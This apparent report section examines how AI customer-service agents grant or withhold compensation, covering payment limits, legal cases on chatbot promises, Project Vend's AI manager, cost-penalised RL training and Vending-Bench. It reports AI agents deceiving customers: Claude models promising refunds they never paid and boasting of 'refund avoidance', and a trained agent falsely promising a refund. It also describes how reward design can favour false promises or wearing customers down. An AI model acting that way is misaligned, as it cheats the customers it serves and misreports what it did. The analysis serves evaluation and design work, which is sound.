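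A total budget limits spending, but it can be unfair to customers. With $30,000 a day, this agent runs out of money after about 5,000 chats. A customer who complains at ten in the morning gets $20, while one with the same complaint at six in the evening gets only an apology. People who can only contact the company after work will regularly lose out. The shortage will be worst on days when the most customers have good reason to complain, such as when a storm delays thousands of parcels.

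The company could release the money hour by hour, which spreads the shortage across the day but doesn't remove it. It could also give all 3,000 customers $10, so that the budget lasts the whole day. Because the first few dollars usually raise satisfaction the most, this may well work better than giving $20 to half of them. The company could also use the budget as an alarm, so that a manager who sees half the money gone by ten o'clock can find out why. In each case, refunds and other entitlements have to stay outside the budget, because the company still owes them when the goodwill money has run out.

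### Promises the agent cannot keep

Payment limits control what an agent pays but not what it writes. Yu and colleagues explicitly exclude rules about what an agent may say from their system. In ServiceBench, one agent offered a customer $300 when its limit was $200, and a cap in the payment software would not have stopped the offer from reaching her. The company may have to honour such an offer in some circumstances.

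The best-known case is Moffatt v. Air Canada. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. He bought flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused because another page of its website ruled out claims after purchase.

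In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning it had not taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate. According to Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha's *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, the tribunal wanted to put the customer, Moffatt, in the position he would have been in without the false statement. It awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages. With fees, the total came to 812.02 dollars, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal also held that a customer could not be expected to know which part of the airline's website to believe.

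The case is a weak precedent, because small-claims decisions don't bind courts in other countries. It also concerned a false description of the airline's existing terms. An agent that offers $300 of goodwill is making a new promise, which raises the different question of whether the company authorized it. Hinojosa argues that customers should be able to rely on "apparent authority", which depends on what the company led them to believe, not on the agent's private instructions. That argument is stronger for someone who asks an ordinary question than for the customer who reportedly spent an hour coaxing a British shop's chatbot towards an 80% discount.

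A Chinese court reached the opposite result in January 2026. A man named Liang had asked an AI system about a university, and it invented a campus. When he challenged it, the system promised to compensate him if it was wrong (with 100,000 yuan, according to the law firm Gowling WLG) and suggested that he sue. Liang sued the developer for nearly 10,000 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected the claim, according to the news outlet Sixth Tone, because an AI system cannot make legally binding declarations itself and the developer had not authorised it to make any on the company's behalf. Neither side appealed.

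The two rulings can be reconciled because their facts differ. Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own fares to a customer, who spent money relying on that description. Liang was using an AI system to look up a university, and the promise it made was unrelated to anything the developer sold. A shop's service agent is much closer to the first case. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out that even if a company isn't bound by the promise, it may still face a claim from a customer who reasonably relied on it, or have a duty to investigate and correct the error. Companies can insure against some of this risk, and Lloyd's of London began offering cover in 2025 for claims caused by AI systems that perform badly.

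Developers can reduce the risk by letting the agent mention compensation only after the payment software has approved it, and by having that software write the sentence that states the amount. They can also scan each message before it goes out and hold any that mentions an unapproved sum. This scan would catch "$300" but could miss "don't worry, we'll cover the whole thing".

Tests need to cover promises too. OpenRouter's version of the airline test checks the final database and looks for required words or numbers in the agent's messages, but it doesn't evaluate the conversation as a whole. When the agent should refuse a request and no particular words are required, it could tell the customer a refund is on its way, do nothing, and pass.

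### Other concessions and lenient approvers

An agent that cannot give one kind of concession may give more of another. This happened in the second phase of the office shop experiment in which an AI agent had earlier lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the company gave the shopkeeper newer models, better tools and a manager, another AI agent named Seymour Cash. One of the manager's jobs was to stop the shopkeeper from giving so much away.

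After the manager arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic notes that refunds and credits gave up all the revenue, while a discount gives up only part of it. It doesn't publish the amounts, so the overall effect on spending is unknown, but the total could have risen. As an invented example, suppose the shop had been giving 100 discounts of $3 and 10 refunds of $15, which cost $450. With 20 discounts and 30 refunds, it would pay $510, and a manager who tracked only discounts would miss the increase.

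The remedy is to apply one limit to all goodwill, measured by its cost to the company. The company then also needs to prevent agents from mislabelling goodwill. If refunds for damaged goods don't count towards the limit, an agent trained to please customers can avoid it by entering "damaged" as the reason. Software that uses records to work out what a customer is owed can prevent much of this, but not when the only evidence is the customer's word.

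The manager also told the shopkeeper that all financial decisions needed its approval, but it approved roughly 89% of requests for generous treatment of customers. It turned down more than a hundred and granted about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of the manager. The two agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic attributes their shared weaknesses to this. If an agent overpays because its training made it too eager to help, a second copy will probably accept its arguments.

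The 89% doesn't by itself prove the manager was careless, because some of the requests may have been reasonable. The shop also changed in several ways during the second phase, so the shift from discounts to refunds may have had other causes. Anthropic found that fixed procedures worked better than the manager. For instance, the shopkeeper had to check the price and delivery time of a new product with its research tools before quoting either, which made its prices higher and more realistic.

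Human approval can also fail as a safeguard. The system described in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) pauses before the agent uses a sensitive tool and waits for someone to approve, but a company can set it to approve automatically, which removes the protection. A person who approves almost every request adds little protection either. Companies can check for this by mixing in a few requests that a careful approver should refuse.

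### Limits during training and limits added later

Stettler, Yu, Uddin and Kang and their colleagues tested only limits added to finished models. Adding limits this way is often the only practical choice, since many companies rent a model they cannot retrain. It also lets a company change its terms overnight. But a limit blocks the agent's preferred action without teaching it a better one. In the test that put credit before cash, one version of the software blocked a premature refund in eight trials, and the agent went on to pay a valid refund in six of them. Another version blocked premature refunds in twelve trials, and the agent went on to pay a valid refund in eight. OpenRouter describes an agent that repeated a rejected booking dozens of times until the test ended.

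If the limits are in place during reinforcement learning, the agent can learn what to do instead of exceeding them. In the earlier example of a late $30 order, training favoured the two refunds. Suppose the software blocks both, and the customers, who had expected the money, each give a 2 instead of a 5. The apology still gets a 3 and the credit a 4, so the average falls to 2.75 and the advantages change as follows.

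| What the agent did | Advantage without a limit | Advantage with refunds blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Apologised | −1.5 | +0.3 |
| Gave a $5 credit | −0.3 | +1.5 |
| Tried to refund the $30 order (twice) | +0.9 each | −0.9 each |

Training now makes the agent more likely to give the credit and less likely to attempt a refund. This works only if the simulated customer reacts badly to a broken promise. Otherwise, the agent may learn to promise refunds it cannot pay.

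An agent trained with limits is still rewarded for satisfaction, so it will tend to use whatever the limits allow. If the largest permitted credit is $10 and customers like it slightly more than $5, the agent will drift towards $10. Including the cost of concessions in the training objective addresses this more directly. The trained habit of staying within limits can also fail under pressure, and it goes out of date when the company changes its terms. It makes sense to train the agent with the same limits it will have with real customers and to keep enforcing them in software afterwards, although none of these four studies compared that with adding limits only after training.

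Kang and colleagues improved an already trained agent by having a second language model follow the conversation and tell the agent which step of the procedure came next. On the airline test, correct refusals rose from 87% to 98%, and the agent completed 59% of the permitted changes, up from 43%. But the system stops only the first unauthorised action after each customer message, so the agent can succeed by immediately trying again. The system is therefore better as guidance alongside a firm limit than as a replacement for one.

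### The cost of discretion

Fixed limits can prevent an agent from doing the right thing in unusual cases. A $5 credit may be reasonable for a late parcel, but not for a wedding suit that arrives after the wedding. Limits can also block ordinary requests. When Kang and colleagues added coded checks from an existing system to GPT 5.4 on the airline test, correct refusals rose from 87% to 97%, but the share of permitted changes the agent completed fell from 43% to 21%. Its overall success on a single attempt fell from 64% to 58%.

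Some of this damage comes from badly written rules. Yu and colleagues found that their language model had turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that also blocked the tools used for authentication, so no conversation could begin. They had to repair or reject 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones for structural faults like this. They also replayed rules against old conversations. On a separate development test, they found one rule that would have refused 95.9% of the relevant actions in conversations that had gone well. Any company can run the same check on its own records before switching a rule on.

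Good rules don't have to make an agent less useful. With the system built by Uddin and colleagues, Kimi K2.5 passed 71% of retail tasks on a single attempt, up from 58%. But its telecom score fell from 91% to 77%, so a method that works for one kind of service may not work for another.

Even better rules won't cover every case, such as the wedding suit. The company can keep the agent's limits tight and let it pass exceptions to human agents who are allowed to give more. This preserves discretion where it is most valuable, but it adds staff costs. Suppose a review takes eight minutes and staff cost $30 an hour, so each review costs $4. If the agent sent all 3,000 of the day's concessions for approval, staff would spend 400 hours reviewing $60,000 of payments, at a cost of $12,000.

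Whether a review pays for itself depends on how often the reviewer says no. Ignoring any business lost through refusals, it saves money when

amount requested × share of requests refused > cost of the review

If a reviewer refuses half of all requests, a $4 review is worth its cost only for requests above $8. If the reviewer refuses only one in nine, as the manager in Anthropic's shop did, the request must be above $36. An approval threshold of $5 would therefore waste money at most companies, while a threshold of $50 could be worthwhile even with a fairly lenient reviewer. The refusal rate doesn't measure the value of review for customers who may deserve more than the agent can give, because the benefit there is a better settlement and perhaps a customer who stays.

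Passing a case on also makes the customer wait and requires the company to have staff available. From 1 January, California will require businesses to try to connect customers with a person within 15 minutes or call them back, as PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports. The timing of the handover may matter as well. In the Taobao experiment, ratings were much lower when the handover came after the customer had become frustrated. Those customers may have been harder to please from the start, but a company can still reduce the risk by having the agent hand the case over as soon as a request exceeds its limit.

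## Training with compensation costs in the objective

Payment limits don't change what an agent is trying to achieve. Developers can change the goal itself by subtracting the cost of each concession from the reward. The simplest version is

S − λ × c

where S is the share of customers whom a response satisfies, c is its cost in dollars, and λ, the penalty weight, is how much satisfaction the developers would give up to save a dollar.

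### What the penalty weight means

For the late $30 order, the apology has a reward of 0.60, the $5 credit 0.70 − 5λ and the refund 0.80 − 30λ. Moving from the credit to the refund adds 0.10 for satisfaction but increases the penalty by 25λ, so the refund has the higher reward only if λ is below 0.004. Moving from the apology to the credit also adds 0.10 but increases the penalty by only 5λ, so the credit is the best choice when λ is between 0.004 and 0.02. Above 0.02, the best choice is to apologise and pay nothing.

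| λ | Apology | Credit | Refund | Best choice | Implied value of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.600 | 0.695 | 0.770 | Refund | $1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.600 | 0.650 | 0.500 | Credit | $100 |
| 0.03 | 0.600 | 0.550 | −0.100 | Apology | $33 |

The company wants the response with the highest v × S − c. Dividing that by v leaves the ranking unchanged and gives S − c/v, so λ is 1/v. This is why the cut-offs of 0.004 and 0.02 are the reciprocals of the earlier break-even values of v, $250 and $50. A team that sets λ to 0.001 because the training runs look good is implicitly assuming that a satisfied customer brings in an extra $1,000.

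The value v should be that of a customer satisfied by a concession, which may be lower than the value of satisfied customers in general. Suppose satisfied customers bring in $250 more than dissatisfied ones, mostly because people stay when the company solves their problem, but customers who are happy only because of a voucher bring in $50 more. The right λ is then 1/50, or 0.02. Using $250 would give 1/250, or 0.004, and the agent would give the cost of each concession a fifth of the weight it should. The cost c should also exclude compensation the company owes, since an agent that loses reward for paying it can learn not to.

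In the earlier group of four dialogues about one late order, deducting 0.1 rating points for every dollar of compensation (λ = 0.1) gave the credit the highest score and the refunds the lowest. This λ means that the company values one rating point at $10. Any λ between 0.04 and 0.2 would put the credit first.

However, standardising the rewards in a group to get advantages can distort the effect of λ. Suppose all four customers give a 5, and the agent has granted three $5 credits and one $6 credit. The rewards then differ only because of the costs, and dividing by the standard deviation scales this difference to the same size however small λ makes it. The $6 credit gets an advantage of −1.7 and the others get +0.6, whether λ is 0.1 or 0.0001.

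*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) explains that when developers add the reward and penalties before standardising the sum, changing one penalty weight also shifts the balance between all the other parts. The researchers instead standardise the reward and the cost separately, then combine them using λ. They tested both methods in a simple game where an agent had to reach a goal and could step on lava or let its battery run low in no more than 1% of cases each. The agent trained on the standardised sum soon avoided both almost entirely, even though the rules allowed some of each. With separate standardising, the agent made use of the allowance.

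For a service agent, the first result would mean giving much less goodwill than the company had budgeted for. The drawback of the remedy is that λ then applies to standardised costs instead of dollars, so it no longer equals 1/v.

### Keeping average spending within a limit

Many companies don't know v but do have a budget. They can look for the agent that satisfies the most customers while its average spending stays within a limit, d:

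maximise average S, subject to average c ≤ d

The limit is a cost constraint. Developers usually enforce it by training on a combined formula, the Lagrangian:

average S − λ × (average c − d)

For any fixed λ, this ranks agents exactly as the simple penalty does, because λ × d is the same for all of them. The difference is that λ now changes during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as "a learned price of constraint violation". After each round, the training software applies a rule such as

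new λ = old λ + step size × (average c − d)

and never lets λ fall below zero. Suppose the limit is $10 a case, the agent is spending $18, λ is 0.003 and the step size is 0.0002. The new λ is 0.003 + 0.0002 × 8 = 0.0046. In the late-order example, that is high enough for training to favour credits over refunds. If average spending then falls to $7, λ comes back down to 0.0040.

With a $10 limit, the agent does best to refund 20% of customers and give the other 80% a credit. This costs an average of $10 a case and satisfies 72% of customers, but people with identical complaints get different treatment by chance. This mix maximizes reward only when λ is 0.004, where a refund and a credit earn the same reward.

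An agent can stay within its budget and still overpay if the budget is too high. The company can use that final λ to check. At 0.004, the last dollar of spending per case raises satisfaction by 0.4 percentage points, which is worth a dollar only if v is at least $250. If v is $100, the mix is worth 100 × 0.72 − 10 = $62 a case, while a credit for everyone would be worth 100 × 0.70 − 5 = $65.

A limit on the average also permits occasional large payments. A single $500 payment in 100 cases has the same average as paying $5 in every case. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes stricter limits, including one that replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee. A cap on each payment is a simpler way to prevent a $500 payment.

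The late-order example also shows why λ can be slow to settle. When λ is slightly above 0.004, training pushes the agent towards giving a $5 credit in every case. Spending then drops below the limit, so λ falls. Once λ is slightly below 0.004, training pushes the agent towards giving a $30 refund in every case, so spending exceeds the limit and λ rises again. Because the agent takes time to change its behaviour, λ has often moved too far before spending changes.

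Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, reduced these swings with a method from control engineering. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. The controller responds to the current excess over the limit, to the excess that has built up over time, and to whether the excess is growing or shrinking. One version of the rule is

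new λ = old λ + K_P × current excess + K_I × sum of past and current excesses + K_D × change in excess

where the three K values, called gains, determine how strongly λ responds to each part. Suppose the limit is a voucher in 30% of dialogues and the agent has just issued one in 50%, an excess of 0.20. The excesses so far add up to 1.0 and λ is 0.30. With gains of 0.2, 0.07 and zero, the new λ is

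0.30 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.07 × 1.0 = 0.41

If the voucher rate then drops to 28%, λ still rises to 0.47 because the earlier excesses continue to count. A positive third gain would counter this by lowering λ when spending falls quickly.

The gains need careful tuning. When *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) varied the third gain in a simulated car task, the violation rate was 51% at one setting and almost 100% at another. For an agent whose behaviour is fixed, the mathematically best λ jumps from zero to its maximum as spending crosses the limit, even when costs are known perfectly. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces that jump with a smooth increase.

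These methods draw on long-standing research into constrained Markov decision processes, in which an agent makes a series of choices to maximise one total while keeping another within a limit. *Safe RLHF* (2023) applied this approach to language models. One model scored how helpful each answer was and another scored how harmful it was, and training alternated between updating the language model and updating λ, the weight on harm. A company can use the same method with the cost of concessions in place of harm.

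### A test on food-delivery complaints

Gao and colleagues included compensation costs in the training objective at Meituan, using a system called InteractCS-RL. The agent it trains handles complaints about late, damaged, cold or missing food. The agent can give one voucher per conversation, but it cannot refund an order or send a replacement.

The researchers used language models to extract 43 customer profiles from anonymised service records. The profiles differ in how the customers talk, how much they reveal and how well they cooperate. Each simulated customer also has a demand. Some insist on a full refund and reject vouchers, some prefer a refund but will negotiate, some will take any compensation, and some mainly want the company to acknowledge the problem. Most customers in the hard test cases insist on a refund, which the agent cannot give. Customers in the easy cases will take any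 compensation or mainly want acknowledgement.

Each of the agent's replies earns a reward with three parts:

final satisfaction + conduct score − λ if the reply issues a voucher

The simulated customer gives the satisfaction rating at the end of the dialogue. For the conduct score, another language model gives each reply 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four principles: how well it suits the customer's temperament, how well it suits the stage of the conversation, its general quality, and whether it follows the business rules. A reply gets zero for business rules if it offers a voucher before the agent has enough information to judge the complaint. The controller starts λ at zero and adjusts it to keep vouchers to 30% of dialogues. Gao and colleagues add the three parts before standardising them, an order that Girgis and colleagues advise against.

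The researchers trained the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model. One language model simulated the customers during training and a different one simulated them in the tests, which makes it less likely that the agent had merely learned the quirks of a single simulator. Each test used 80 simulated customers and ran three times. Satisfaction is on a scale of 1 to 5.

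| Model | Satisfaction, hard cases | Vouchers, hard cases | Satisfaction, easy cases | Vouchers, easy cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.91 | 70.0% | 2.12 | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.96 | 76.7% | 2.21 | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.73 | 91.9% | 1.93 | 94.2% |
| LongCat-Flash | 2.18 | 93.3% | 2.32 | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 2.13 | 77.5% | 2.27 | 75.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 2.74 | 30.8% | 2.82 | 34.6% |
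| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 1.88 | 37.9% | 2.09 | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained | 3.05 | 27.5% | 3.21 | 28.7% |

The four large models, which were not trained for this job, issued vouchers in 70% to 93% of hard cases but still got satisfaction ratings of only about 2. The trained 14B model issued vouchers in only 27.5% of hard cases and got a higher average rating of 3.05.

The comparison with the large models overstates the cost saving from training, because the untrained 14B model already issued far fewer vouchers than they did. In the easy cases, it was already within the 30% limit. Training lowered its voucher rate by about ten percentage points in the hard cases and by one in the easy cases. Its main improvement was in satisfaction, which rose by more than a point in both. Training cut the 7B model's vouchers by more than half, but left it slightly above the limit in the hard cases and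 clearly above it in the easy ones.

The controller responded to the limit it was given. In a separate comparison, an agent with a 30% limit settled at about 28% and one with a 20% limit at about 20%. Under the 20% limit, λ had to rise sharply a second time when the agent began issuing more vouchers again. The training also didn't make the agents worse at other service work. On τ²-bench, the 14B model's success rate rose from 16% to 28% on airline tasks, from 17.5% to 24.6% on telecom tasks and from 44.7% to 47.4% on retail tasks.

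But the controller works only during training. The agent keeps its learned habits afterward, so a different mix of complaints can take its spending over the limit. Training agents to follow a budget stated in their instructions might solve this. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) reports that agents adjusted to stated budgets, including amounts they had not seen in training. Those budgets limited text, tool calls and steps, so the method still needs to be tested with money.

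### How much the penalty contributed

Gao and colleagues also tested what each part of the reward added in the hard cases by training versions of the 7B agent with parts removed.

| Training of the 7B model | Vouchers | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 2.13 |
| Conduct score only | 41.2% | 2.42 |
| Conduct score and satisfaction, no penalty | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| Both, with a fixed penalty | 24.6% | 2.52 |
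| Both, with an adaptive penalty | 30.8% | 2.74 |

The version without a penalty exceeded the 30% limit, but adding satisfaction to the reward had not raised its voucher rate, which was half that of the untrained model. Gao and colleagues say they built the agent from the original Qwen2.5 models, and they report high voucher rates early in the two runs that compared limits. Even if the agent had started from the 7B model trained to imitate good conversations, whose voucher rate was 41.7%, its rate would have fallen slightly.

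The conduct score alone produced most of the reduction, lowering the rate from 77.5% to 41.2%. This is plausible because the conduct score already penalised premature vouchers. The adaptive penalty accounts for the final eight percentage points. A company with a generous agent might therefore save a good deal by rewarding it for investigating complaints properly, even before adding the adaptive penalty. The conduct score also improved complaint handling. When Gao and colleagues removed it from the full method, the mark that a language model gave the agent for reasoning and following business rules fell from 10.07 to 9.56 out of 12.

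The agent with the adaptive penalty satisfied customers more than the one with no penalty. This is surprising because an agent with no limit can do everything that a limited agent can, so a limit cannot raise the highest achievable satisfaction. Training may have found a better approach because the penalty made vouchers less attractive and led the agent to try explanation and negotiation, which would suit customers who reject vouchers anyway. The difference could also be due to chance, since it is 0.14 points and the final agent's own average varied by about 0.10 between repeated tests.

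The fixed penalty gave the lowest satisfaction of the three versions that had both rewards, and Gao and colleagues conclude that it suppressed vouchers too strongly. But λ may just have been too high, and a lower fixed value might have brought vouchers close to 30%. The result is therefore better evidence that an adaptive penalty saves developers from having to search for the right value than that fixed penalties are worse in principle. A simpler adaptive rule without the PID controller left vouchers at 34.5%.

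Other research also doesn't settle whether a fixed or an adaptive penalty is better. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of the adaptive one in Safe RLHF. The study of agents with stated budgets compared several objectives with fixed and learned penalties, and none was best on every criterion. A fixed penalty suits a company that knows v, because the company can set λ to 1/v and let total spending vary with the complaints it receives. An adaptive penalty is more useful when the budget is firm and v is unknown.

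The voucher rate is also an incomplete measure of cost because it ignores the vouchers' value. An agent that gives $5 vouchers in 30% of dialogues spends an average of $1.50 per dialogue, while one that gives $10 vouchers at the same rate spends $3, but the controller would treat the two agents as equal. If an agent can choose the amount, the penalty should depend on the dollar value of the vouchers it gives.

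The cost measure also fails to count promises. In one dialogue that the researchers present as a success, a customer refused to send a photo and insisted on a refund. The trained 7B agent finally said it would start the refund immediately, which it had no power to do. The agent issued no voucher, so the dialogue counted as costing nothing, and the agent received full marks for logic. A cost term therefore has to cover what the agent promises as well as what it pays.

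The satisfaction ratings come from simulated customers, who place no later orders, and the researchers acknowledge that real customers may behave less predictably. The experiment shows that developers can train an agent to stay close to a spending limit while improving its simulated ratings, but not whether 30% was a good limit.

### Profit as the whole objective

Satisfaction is in the objective only because it stands in for future business, so developers could drop it and reward profit directly. This works well when they know the profit by the end of the conversation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a language model to bargain as a buyer. When it reached a deal, its reward was

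(budget − price) ÷ (budget − seller's cost)

If the model had a budget of $50 and the seller's cost was $30, agreeing on a price of $35 earned a reward of 0.75. Ending without a deal earned zero, and offering more than the budget earned −1. Before training, the model tended to open with an offer close to its budget. It then learned to open very low, which caused many negotiations to fail, and later learned to persuade the seller while still offering little.

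Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, similarly trained an AI seller to negotiate with several buyers, using the profit from the deal as the main reward. They argue that ordinary language models make poor concessions because their training rewards politeness and cooperation. Their seller earned more than leading general-purpose models did.

When a complaint chat ends, the company knows the cost of a concession but not its benefit. If the reward is the profit known at that point, an apology earns 0, a $5 credit earns −5 and a $30 refund earns −30, so the agent would learn never to offer credits or refunds. To include the benefit in the reward, developers have to wait and see what the customer buys afterward.

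Later purchases are also a very noisy signal. In the late-order example with v at $100, the credit raises average future margin by $10. Suppose customers' future margins have a standard deviation of $200, because some people order every week and others move away. A randomised trial would need about 6,300 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the rise in satisfaction from 60% to 70% would take only about 350 in each group. If training compared four customers at a time by their later spending, chance would largely determine which response it reinforced.

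Old records contain far more customers, but they can be misleading. Suppose human agents gave credits to 80 of 100 angry customers and 20 of 100 calm ones.

| Customers | Stayed after a credit | Stayed without a credit |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Calm | 18 of 20 (90%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| All | 58 of 100 (58%) | 76 of 100 (76%) |

The credit helped both kinds of customer, but it looks harmful in the bottom row because most credits went to people who were already likely to leave. Analysts can correct for this by giving more weight to the rarer combinations. For example, each calm customer who got a credit counts five times because only one in five calm customers got one. After weighting, 70% stay with a credit and 62.5% stay without one, a gain of 7.5 percentage points. This correction works only if the company recorded which customers were angry.

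Ramachandiran, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Next Best Action*, used this kind of weighting at Lyft, a ride-hailing company. They divided riders into eight groups by how recently they had travelled, how often, and how much they had spent. They used 52 weeks of records to estimate how a coupon changed the immediate value to Lyft of riders in each group and their chance of moving into another group. They then calculated which groups should get coupons to produce the most long-term value within Lyft's usual coupon budget.

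Past coupons had gone relatively often to the best customers, but hardly raised their value. The new plan moved some coupons to high-spending riders who had stopped travelling and to new riders who might form a habit. The researchers estimated that this would raise lifetime value by 19% compared with past practice, and by 8% compared with a plan that considered only the immediate effect. They calculated both figures from a further 16 weeks of records, and no rider had received coupons under the new plan.

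The method also produces a λ for the budget, which measures how much long-term value the next dollar of coupons would bring. Managers can use it to see when more spending is no longer worthwhile. However, the "lifetime" value mostly reflects the near term, because the calculation discounts future value by 10% a week. A dollar that a rider brings in a year from now counts for less than half a cent. A company that used such a short horizon for complaints would undervalue goodwill that keeps customers for years.

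Developers can use an estimate of long-term value to train a language model. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGP*, trained one this way to set discounts on an Alibaba marketplace. They considered live experimentation risky and had no reliable simulator, so they trained a value estimator on more than 5 million logged steps from six months of sales. The estimator ranked possible discount changes, and the language model learned to prefer the higher-ranked ones. To reduce noise, they compared each product with successful products in the same category. A service company could similarly compare a customer's later spending with that of similar customers.

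In a 14-day live test, sales were 13.21% higher and return on investment was 7.59% higher than with Alibaba's existing system. This is stronger evidence than Lyft's calculation, but two weeks is a short time to test long-term value. The discounts were also applied to products, so the test doesn't show whether customers learn to complain more often when they are compensated.

Short-term results can also be misleading. In *DMRL* (2026), a study of advertising recommendations, one method improved short-term measures but lowered lifetime value by 0.049%, and another raised a one-day measure by 1.48% but lifetime value by only 0.005%. A learned estimate of value is itself a proxy, so an agent trained against it for long enough may find responses for which the estimate is too high.

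Companies can avoid much of this difficulty by using purchase data to set λ instead of rewarding each conversation by what the customer later buys. If a large randomised trial finds that credits raise satisfaction by 10 percentage points and future margin by $6 per customer, each additional satisfied customer is worth $60, so λ is 1/60, or about 0.017. The agent can learn from ratings, which are quick and plentiful, while the slower purchase data set their dollar value. The company would need to repeat the trial periodically, because a credit can lose value once customers expect one.

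## Agents that refund too little

A penalty on concessions discourages every payment it counts, including payments the company owes. In the late-order example, the shop's terms promised nothing for late delivery, so the whole $30 refund was goodwill. Suppose instead that the law entitles the customer to her money back. If the cost term treats all refunds alike, the refund's reward is still 0.80 − 30λ. Training then favours a $5 credit over the $30 refund she is owed when λ is between 0.004 and 0.02, and an apology when λ is above 0.02.

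An agent can refund too little even when the company has chosen λ correctly. If a satisfied customer is worth $100, the right λ for goodwill is 0.01, and at that value the agent gives credits. Over 100 such cases, the company keeps $2,500 that belongs to its customers, while satisfaction falls only from 80% to 70%. Most of these customers still leave a good rating, perhaps because they don't know their rights, so the score does little to protect them.

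### Cheaper than an open refusal

An agent can earn an even higher reward by promising the refund and not paying it. The customer answers the survey before she checks her bank account, so she rates the chat as if she had received the money. The false promise earns 0.80 with nothing deducted, which is more than the real refund earns at any λ above zero and more than the credit or the apology earns.

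An agent can also save money by wearing customers out with requests that may each look reasonable on their own. Suppose the shop owes 100 customers $30 each, and the agent asks every one of them for a photo, then a form, then a new explanation. If a fifth of the remaining customers give up at each request, about 51 get their refund, and the shop pays about $1,530 instead of $3,000.

Whether training encourages this depends on how developers treat abandoned chats. If they count them as dissatisfied customers, wearing people down roughly halves the average reward of 0.80 − 30λ. That helps the agent only if the reward is negative, which happens when λ is above roughly 0.027. If developers leave abandoned chats out of the satisfaction figure, as a survey usually does, satisfaction stays at 80% while the average cost drops to about $15, so the agent gains from wearing customers down at any positive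 λ.

### Vending-Bench

The best-known evidence of an AI agent withholding refunds comes from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for one year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. It pays $2 a day for the location, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Each simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Unhappy customers can write at any time to demand refunds, a feature Andon Labs added after running real vending machines.

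The instructions make profit the agent's primary goal and state that only its final bank balance counts. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), an article on a website about Anthropic's models, quotes a blunter instruction to "do whatever it takes" to maximise that balance. Under either wording, a refund lowers the agent's score, and customer satisfaction doesn't count separately.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, ended the year with an average of $8,017.59, a record at the time. In one run, a customer called Bonnie complained about an expired Snickers bar. According to Claude World, the model promised her $3.50 but never sent it, and wrote in its reasoning that "every dollar counts" and that answering further emails would cost more than the refund. At the end of the year it listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies, which by its own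 count had saved hundreds of dollars. Andon Labs, quoted in the business magazine Inc., included "lying to customers about refunds" among the model's concerning actions.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that two later Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, also lied about paying refunds, but that the testers found no such lies from Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) gives the clearest figures on refunds, from a version of the test in which several models compete at the same location. The most recent results in the table come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

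| Model | Average balance after a year alone | Conduct towards customers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Promised a refund and did not pay it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lied about paying refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Well below Opus 4.7 | No deception found |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Paid customers $8.54 in six competitive runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Paid customers $655 and still won the competition |
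| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Refused refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Refused most refunds |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied; no figure for refunds |

Withholding refunds doesn't seem to have made much difference to which model earned the most. If GPT-5.6 Sol's $655 also covers six runs, it refunded about $108 more per run than Opus 5 did, which is around 1% of what Opus 5 earned on its own. Andon Labs says the model with the highest balance in the table never lied. Opus 4.8 earned much less than its predecessor, but it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and often left its machine mostly empty, so its low balance doesn't show how much honesty reduces earnings.

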